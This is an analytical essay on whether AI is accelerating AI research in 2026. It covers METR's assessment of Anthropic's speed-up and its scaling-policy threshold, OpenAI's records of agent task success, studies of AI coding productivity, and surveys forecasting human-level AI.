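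At the time, Anthropic attributed the Mythos jump to human efforts and would not give details, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump. METR likewise believes that causes other than AI played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but Rodriguez says they cannot explain why it has lasted. METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

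A rate 1.9 times the earlier one is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, or about 0.7, it would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. The table applies the same 80 per cent guess to the other estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Overall pace, relative to before | Pace with AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result across analysis choices | 1.1 | about 1.1 |
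| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | about 1.3 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | about 1.7 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | about 2.4 |
| Highest result across analysis choices | 2.9 | about 2.5 |

This calculation combines figures for different periods. The 1.9 is an average over the year from October 2025, whereas the 80 per cent is for October 2026. If AI contributed less early in the year, its average contribution was smaller than the table suggests.

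Some published evidence supports a large role for AI. The acceleration began around the time that Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that staff had found very promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. This does not show that Claude has good research taste, because the person still supplies the ideas and recognises the good results. Staff also said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. For step 2, METR's assessment is therefore good evidence that AI can do much of the work in AI research, but not that it can do all of it.

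METR found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It also infers a significant risk that further progress will bring faster acceleration. That inference is directly relevant to step 3, but finding no obstacles is weaker evidence than measuring returns. If r is below 1, progress could continue for a year without any obvious bottleneck and then slow down.

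### Why a twelvefold gain for staff is not a twelvefold gain for the company

In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said that on average it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Staff put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain in productivity is not the same as the company's.

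Several things reduce the effect on the company as a whole. Suppose AI really makes a researcher 12 times as fast, but only at tasks that used to fill 60 per cent of the week. The other 40 per cent takes as long as before, so a week's work now takes 45 per cent of a week, and the researcher works about 2.2 times as fast overall. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power count equally and σ is 1, 2.2 times the labour multiplies research output by the square root of 2.2, or about 1.5. Better software is also only one source of AI progress. If software and training compute had each supplied half of the earlier progress, the company's AI would now improve about 1.25 times as fast as before.

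People are also poor judges of their own speed, as METR's 2025 trial of programmers showed, and a few very high answers can raise an average. *wunan's shortform* discusses an earlier Anthropic system card in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 but a mean of over 3. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the effect of early-2026 AI tools on the value of their work, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*, and METR doubts even that figure.

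The rise in Anthropic's figures could still be informative. If staff always overestimated by the same factor, a doubling of their answers would mean that uplift had really doubled. But nobody knows whether that factor has stayed constant. For example, staff may now use AI for work they would never have attempted without it, and count the weeks the work would have taken them as time saved.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies the same reasoning in reverse to calculate how much AI must help researchers if it has doubled the company's pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. If training compute keeps growing as before, better software has to supply all the extra progress. Software would have to improve three times as fast if it used to supply half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if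 it used to supply two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Because experiments matter as much as labour in her model, she squares these numbers to get a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour.

Cotra then adjusts for diminishing returns. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the pace. She thinks the necessary uplift may be about tenfold after several months, and notes that this is close to the twelvefold figure in the polls. The calculation is very sensitive to its assumptions, which weakens the support this agreement provides. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, as METR guesses, the same steps give a necessary uplift of 4 to 6 times before the adjustment for diminishing returns. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

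If METR is right about AI's contribution, its estimates are evidence about how far labour can replace computing power. A speed-up of 1.7 for Anthropic implies that AI made software progress at least twice as fast. If σ is 0.5 and labour and computing power have equal weights, extra labour alone could at most double research output. METR's central estimate therefore makes such a severe shortage of computing power less likely, unless Anthropic also began to expand its computing for experiments faster than before. The estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models would not be evidence against such a shortage.

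### What the companies report about themselves

The simplest company measure is AI's share of new code. Anthropic reported in June that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In August it called the share a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The share reflects how widely staff use Claude, but it is a poor measure of research speed. It leaves out choosing and interpreting experiments, and it has little room to rise however much AI improves.

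Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring step 2. It estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so any errors in how they classify work as led by Claude would affect the result.

Even if the index is accurate, it cannot account for the whole speed-up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the other 74 per cent at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up requires AI to help with the work that people still lead, and staff told METR that it does. The index could therefore rise slowly while research sped up a great deal, or rise quickly with little effect on speed if agents took over work that was not delaying research.

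Anthropic also tests how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, so Model 2's eight-point gain over Mythos Preview may be partly due to chance or differences in training.

OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern milestone is compatible with METR's finding that AI mostly assists. These figures don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic is ahead, because OpenAI's milestone is a level of ability and Anthropic's index is a share of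 work. A system could reach the intern milestone without making the whole company much faster if people had to spend a long time choosing its tasks and checking its results.

Outside reviewers have already found weaknesses in this kind of evidence. In May, METR examined Anthropic's argument, in its February Risk Report, that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk through automated research. METR thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release.

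### Anthropic's threshold of two

Whether the speed-up is slightly below or slightly above 2 matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Cotra explains that the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automation plausibly explains the change. According to Rodriguez, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

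Anthropic's public Risk Report of August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

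METR reviewed both versions alongside its assessment. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

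No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, since METR's interval for a similar figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's public statement may have been correct, but readers could learn from it only whether the central estimate was above or below 2. From the private version, they would have learned that the company was close to 2 and unsure whether it had crossed it. The estimate also depends on the baseline, because the same present pace would look like a larger speed-up if growth before October 2025 was unusually slow.

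Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He promised the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy and the new safety measures it was taking.

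Cotra quotes an early November filing for Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, in which the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its present pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic had not said what it would do, only that it was evaluating the implications. This admission is important, but it comes from the same company data that METR examined, so it does not independently confirm the speed-up.

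### How the next scores could settle the matter

METR compares the average pace of progress before October 2025 with the average pace after it. This shows that progress sped up, but not whether it is still speeding up. How far forecasters should revise their expectations depends largely on whether the acceleration is continuing.

The table shows how much progress each of four patterns would bring after October 2026, measured in years of progress at the earlier pace. In the steady acceleration, progress starts at twice the earlier pace and reaches three times the earlier pace a year later. The runaway follows a sequence that Rodriguez describes, in which the next two years' worth of progress takes six months, the following two years' worth takes three months, and so on.

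| Pattern | By April 2027 | By October 2027 | By October 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump, then 1.4 times the earlier pace | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Lasting doubling of the pace | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Steady acceleration | 1.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| Runaway | 2.0 | no finite value | no value |

The runaway would be easy to recognise by April 2027, because Anthropic's scores would have risen as much in six months as in the previous year. A lasting doubling and a steady acceleration would still look almost the same then, because the difference between 1.0 and 1.1 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the index, and telling them apart would probably take until 2028. A runaway with a longer first step would also look like a steady acceleration for a while.

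If Anthropic's staff and chips keep growing as before, a lasting doubling in the pace of software progress would mean that AI was contributing more to research each year. In the growth equation, software can keep improving at twice its old pace only if research input also grows at twice its old rate. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its earlier pace. A constant doubled pace would therefore mean that improvements in AI were just offsetting diminishing returns, and a further rise would mean that they were more than offsetting them.

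METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently, and lists this as one reason its estimate may be too low. Such a rise would fit a steady acceleration or a runaway better than a single change of pace, but there is not yet enough evidence to tell the first two apart.

### Relying on evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The version METR submitted was about 100 pages long, according to thezvi. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

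METR's greater access to Anthropic's data did not lead to more public disclosure. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, but it made no redactions. In November, METR could draw on much more sensitive data, and Anthropic withheld much more from the public.

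McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for keeping particular techniques secret. It's weaker for summary figures, such as how AI's share of the acceleration has changed from month to month, which might reveal much less to a competitor. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions covered summary figures.

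There are good reasons to think METR reported its findings honestly. It takes no payment for its assessments, its staff had not expected a large acceleration, and it contradicted Anthropic's public position. It had also criticised the company's evidence in May. However, METR's future work depends partly on companies giving it access, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and could benefit from a finding that its technology was improving quickly. But the same finding put the company at or near its own safety threshold, so it is hard to say which result would have suited Anthropic better.

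An honest evaluator can still misread the evidence. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic left public. He is right that an objection to the scores does not refute the whole assessment, but Ord could propose a rival explanation for the scores only because he could see them. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic has been able to do the same for the redacted evidence, so it deserves less weight than public evidence of the same apparent strength.

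The findings also differ in how much of their support is public. METR published the speed-up in test scores together with the range of results from other methods. Outsiders can compare the scores of released models with public tests, and will be able to check more scores if Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4. The analysis of bottlenecks and the reasoning behind the 80 per cent guess are mostly secret. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's scores have risen faster since late 2025, less confident that AI is the main reason, and least confident that nothing will slow the process down.

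Releasing the models would not reveal how much of the speed-up came from AI. Checking that would require a second evaluator to examine the same files, or Anthropic to publish more of them. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress obtain the information by subpoena.

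## Records of real work and the wider economy

OpenAI and Google have published records of how often AI agents complete research tasks that the companies' staff give them. These records are the main evidence against an imminent singularity, because the agents do far worse on such tasks than their test scores suggest. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI.

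### Naam's case against the charts

Ramez Naam used this evidence in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), published in September, to argue that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues published a much higher estimate of the feedback the same month, putting it at a little over half the strength required. Naam added that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

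In November Naam turned to the length of task that agents can complete. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he reads the companies' data as showing that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extending METR's chart using the Epoch Capabilities Index gives expected lengths of roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times the lengths he found. The forecast in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

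A large gap may close quickly if AI improves exponentially. Naam points out that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is therefore that the 80 per cent length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't establish a trend.

### What OpenAI's figures show

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. METR, by contrast, times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI's success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

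The November report covers what agents achieve on their own. OpenAI estimates that their success rate doubled between March and October on tasks of two to four hours and rose even faster on longer ones. OpenAI and Naam can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. The last two rows of the table come from drawing a curve like METR's through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

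| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50 per cent length grew almost as fast as METR's horizons, while the 80 per cent length hardly grew. Agents became much better at long tasks that they used to fail, but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80 per cent row is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the two groups. If the success rate on the longer tasks in March had been 12 per cent instead of 13, the same method would show no growth at 80 per cent, while the 50 per cent row would change much less.

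Forecasts depend heavily on the success rate chosen. If the task length at 50 per cent success keeps doubling every five months, it will reach a working month in the spring of 2029, about two years later than METR's horizon for tidy tasks would. At 80 per cent success, with a doubling time of 19 months, it would reach a working month in about 2041. The slower forecast relies on the fragile row, so it is poor evidence for any particular date.

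### Why the gap may overstate the weakness of AI

Part of the gap may come from measuring task length by different workers' speeds. METR's task lengths are based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their code well, a two-hour task at OpenAI could take one of METR's programmers a day or more. A tenfold correction would shrink Naam's gap for OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, and nobody has timed both groups on the same OpenAI tasks.

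The tasks that researchers delegate also change. OpenAI reports that agents succeed 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If tasks were split evenly between the two kinds and monitoring then grew to three-quarters of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 52 to about 66 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports the company's warning that such changes may explain part of the rise. But researchers who trust a better model may also give it harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of its progress.

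Another reply to Naam is that companies use models the public has not seen. METR's finding that Anthropic is speeding up depends on unreleased models, and Anthropic has published no task records like OpenAI's. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guesses that OpenAI's spending on agents jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's records already include work by a model that outsiders could not yet use. Unreleased models would then explain Naam's gap only if Anthropic's were far ahead of OpenAI's, or if many of OpenAI's agents still ran on older models.

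The most persuasive reply is that AI can speed people up long before it reaches 80 per cent reliability. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and writing the instructions and checking the result take half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. At a success rate of 23 per cent, delegating saves about 6 per cent of the researcher's time on average. At 46 per cent, it saves 29 per cent. The agents' progress since March could therefore have turned a negligible benefit into a substantial one, even if the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time hardly changed. However, if instructions and checking take an hour and a half, delegating loses time even at 46 per cent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that apparently finished work often contains mistakes that need a lot of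 correction, so checking can be slow.

OpenAI's staff behave as if agents help them. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from half a day in May. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments told OpenAI that fewer people were coming, and one team has stopped holding them. The elevenfold rise in agent time shows that researchers find more agents worth running, but agent time is an input to research, so the rise doesn't show that they make discoveries eleven times as fast.

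A survey of 101 research staff gives a better idea of the benefit. It asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answers were 40 per cent of their team's headcount or 30 per cent of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, so agents multiply labour by about 1.7. If labour and computing power count equally and can replace each other moderately well (σ = 1), research output rises about 1.3-fold based on the first answer and 1.2-fold based on the second. These figures are very rough and rest on hypothetical choices, but they are far below the twelvefold gain in personal productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. Another OpenAI poll suggests a somewhat larger benefit. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer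 plus a model from 2024.

OpenAI's results have not sped up much either. Its own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch's, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17 per cent faster, and small differences between the two indices could explain some of the gap. METR found a far larger change at Anthropic. OpenAI's heaviest use of agents is recent, though, and a model takes months to train, so any effect of the agents working in October would appear in models released in 2027.

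People still supply most of the ideas. Researchers attributed all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. OpenAI's records show, for step 2, that AI is doing a growing part of research but still fails at more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

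### From code to finished products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had told them to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the shared code. At the level of AI use reached by April 2026, developers submitted about 1.8 times as many as before.

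The records suggest that most of the increase in output was real, although a public target gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. Output rose when each developer began to use AI, not when the company announced its target, and it doubled only after about nine months with the tool. Some of the gain came from developers working more. They were active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and did more of their work outside office hours. The records do not show whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

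AI tools can increase the amount of code programmers write by much more than the amount of finished software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared their numbers of commits, or saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30 per cent. Four app marketplaces had moderately more new apps, but total use did not rise.

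People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and publish it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which makes the two strong complements. In the standard formula with equal weights, 2.8 times as much coding raises output by about 24 per cent, and unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 per cent. The observed rise in releases is close to that limit. If AI research has the same structure, faster coding alone has already produced most of the gain it can, and the next gains must come from automating the work people still do.

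This doesn't settle whether AI research has that structure. An elasticity measured while people do the reviewing will no longer apply if AI learns to review. App downloads are also a poor guide to research, because people have only so many hours a day to use apps, whereas an AI company can use a better training method as soon as one of its teams has tested it.

An earlier and broader study found a much smaller effect. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python and applied it to over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, but this raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. That figure is an average over all developers, including those who hardly used AI, and much of the data predates autonomous agents.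 Even so, the study shows that AI can write a large share of code without greatly increasing output.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have built such observations into a general theory. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, making useful products, and diffusion, the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. They think diffusion sets the pace of economic change. Factories gained little from electric motors at first, because they put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors. Hospitals, courts and banks have further reasons to move slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm and the law holds someone responsible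 for them.

Adoption figures fit this account fairly well. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7 per cent of firms said in September 2023 that they used AI to produce goods or services, and just under 10 per cent said so two years later. That is fast growth from a low base. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for one small job the same as one that has reorganised around it, so the figures are weak evidence of how deeply AI has changed the work. The bureau has since widened its question, which raises the later percentages, so they can't be compared with these.

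National productivity has changed even less. Output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019 and by about 2 per cent a year from 2019 to 2025. The difference is hard to interpret because the pandemic closed many low-productivity businesses for a time. In the Stanford version of Nordhaus's tests, productivity growth was still neutral in July 2026.

Narayanan does not claim that any of this rules out an intelligence explosion. In a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the normal-technology view holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, which he thinks people should take seriously. But he denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. So someone can accept his whole account of diffusion and still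 worry about steps 3 and 4.

### An explosion that the economy would not show

Believers in a near-term intelligence explosion reply that it could begin and end inside a few companies before it visibly affected the economy. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined hundreds of millions of automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. They would need only the computers the company already had, not customers, factories or new laws.

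National statistics could hardly detect a speed-up in AI research. If 10,000 AI researchers became ten times as productive, that would be like adding 90,000 researchers to an American workforce of about 160 million, an increase of less than 0.06 per cent. Ordinary revisions to the productivity figures are larger. Flat productivity is good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but almost no evidence about how fast AI research is moving. This limitation does not apply to OpenAI's task records, which come from inside one of the companies where an intelligence explosion would happen.

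A middle position is that an intelligence explosion inside AI companies would not get very far without the rest of the world. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most kinds of work. In most cases, the post argues, the data do not exist, and simulations would not fill the gap, partly because automated researchers could not judge success at work they did not yet understand. If this is right, AI would have to spread through the economy before it could surpass people across the board, and the speed of that spread would limit both the explosion and its effects. But programming, mathematics and breaking into computers can all be practised on a computer, and AI that became superhuman only in those fields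 might still be very hard to control.

The best way to distinguish the two views would be to compare how fast AI improves inside the companies with how fast their staff and computing power grow. If progress kept accelerating while those inputs grew at their usual pace, the feedback would be strong, whatever the productivity statistics showed. If faster progress required equally faster growth in inputs, AI development would look like other industries where research gets harder. The evidence so far is disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

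OpenAI's task records could provide useful evidence within a year if the company applied the same test to a fixed mix of tasks. The 80 per cent length was 16 minutes in October 2026. By October 2027 it would reach about 25 minutes at the slow pace in the table, or more than two hours if it doubled every four months, as METR's horizons have. Steady exponential growth could produce even the two-hour result, so that result would not prove that an explosion had begun. But a result near 25 minutes would make it hard to argue that AI was about to take over whole research projects without people checking its work.

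## Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Published forecasts of when AI will match or replace people range from 2027 to the end of the century. They contradict one another less than they seem to, because they concern different events and rest on different assumptions.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In four surveys since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences the same core questions. The surveys' main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what is feasible, not what companies will adopt, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

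| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The newest results appeared only in September 2026 and predate almost two years of progress. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on them, says that about 10 per cent of the 19,874 invitations received a response. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list of invitees.

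In these answers, the expected date for human-level AI moved 19 years closer in eight years, mostly between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out. This doesn't fit the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, which would mean the expected date got a year later every year.

Forecasts can change more with the wording of a question than with a year of AI progress. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. In 2024, the 50 per cent date for occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks, even though a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found a similar gap in the 2023 survey and could not explain it. The respondents asked about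 occupations had just considered truck drivers and surgeons, so they may have thought harder about physical work, or about adoption despite instructions to ignore it.

Another difference in wording affected the 2023 results. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance, and their combined forecast was 17 years. Others gave the chance of HLMI by particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. AI Impacts gives the two versions equal weight. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must also choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. So no single date from these surveys deserves much trust, but the change between surveys is more informative because the wording stayed the same.

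AI Impacts also asks about step 3. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave the argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29 per cent of respondents in 2016 thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, while 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median estimate of the chance of such explosive progress within two years of HLMI was 20 per cent in all three surveys, and within thirty years it was 80 per cent.

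Seven years of better AI made researchers expect human-level machines sooner but didn't change their minds about what would follow. Only 299 people answered the question about the argument in 2023, and few AI researchers study research productivity. The question also covers technology as a whole, so someone who expects AI software to advance much faster than factories and laboratories should answer no.

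Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, computing could be a bottleneck, and adding millions of AI researchers would speed up progress less than one might expect from their number. But the answers varied widely, and suspiciously many people chose 0 or 100 per cent, so some may have misunderstood the question.

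The median respondent in 2024 gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Portfolio also reports that 34 per cent wanted AI progress to be faster over the next five years, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent at the current speed. Estimates of such remote risks are unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how researchers asked.

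In a much smaller poll, AI researchers disagreed even about the present. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 of them in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26 per cent thought AI that speeds up its own development with little human help already existed, and another 21 per cent expected it within two years. In interviews at Anthropic that autumn, METR found that AI was still mainly assisting people. Some of the 26 per cent probably had a milder form of this in mind.

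### Forecasting panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a fixed panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, whose answers the institute compares with the public's. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Unlike AI Impacts, it asks many questions whose answers will be known within a few years and then scores the forecasts, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

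The results of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey are easy to misread. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario for AI progress when 2030 came. The average answer was 23 per cent, which an early version of the institute's report presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But the average would also be 23 per cent if every panellist were sure that progress would be moderate and expected 23 per cent of the others to call it rapid. According to readers' comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after criticism, much of it from a blogger called titotal.

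In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' answers therefore imply only about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, half of 80 per cent. The survey came before METR's report and most of the public warnings of 2026.

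Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and revise forecasts, has much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its median date for "weakly general AI" was 23 August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and its median for the first general AI system was October 2032, based on about 1,900. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test, do well on questions about ambiguous pronouns and on school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game quickly. The stronger question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Neither question requires the AI to do AI research, so a company could automate its whole research staff and still fail the stronger test because its robotics weren't good enough.

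### The AI Futures Project's update of November 2026

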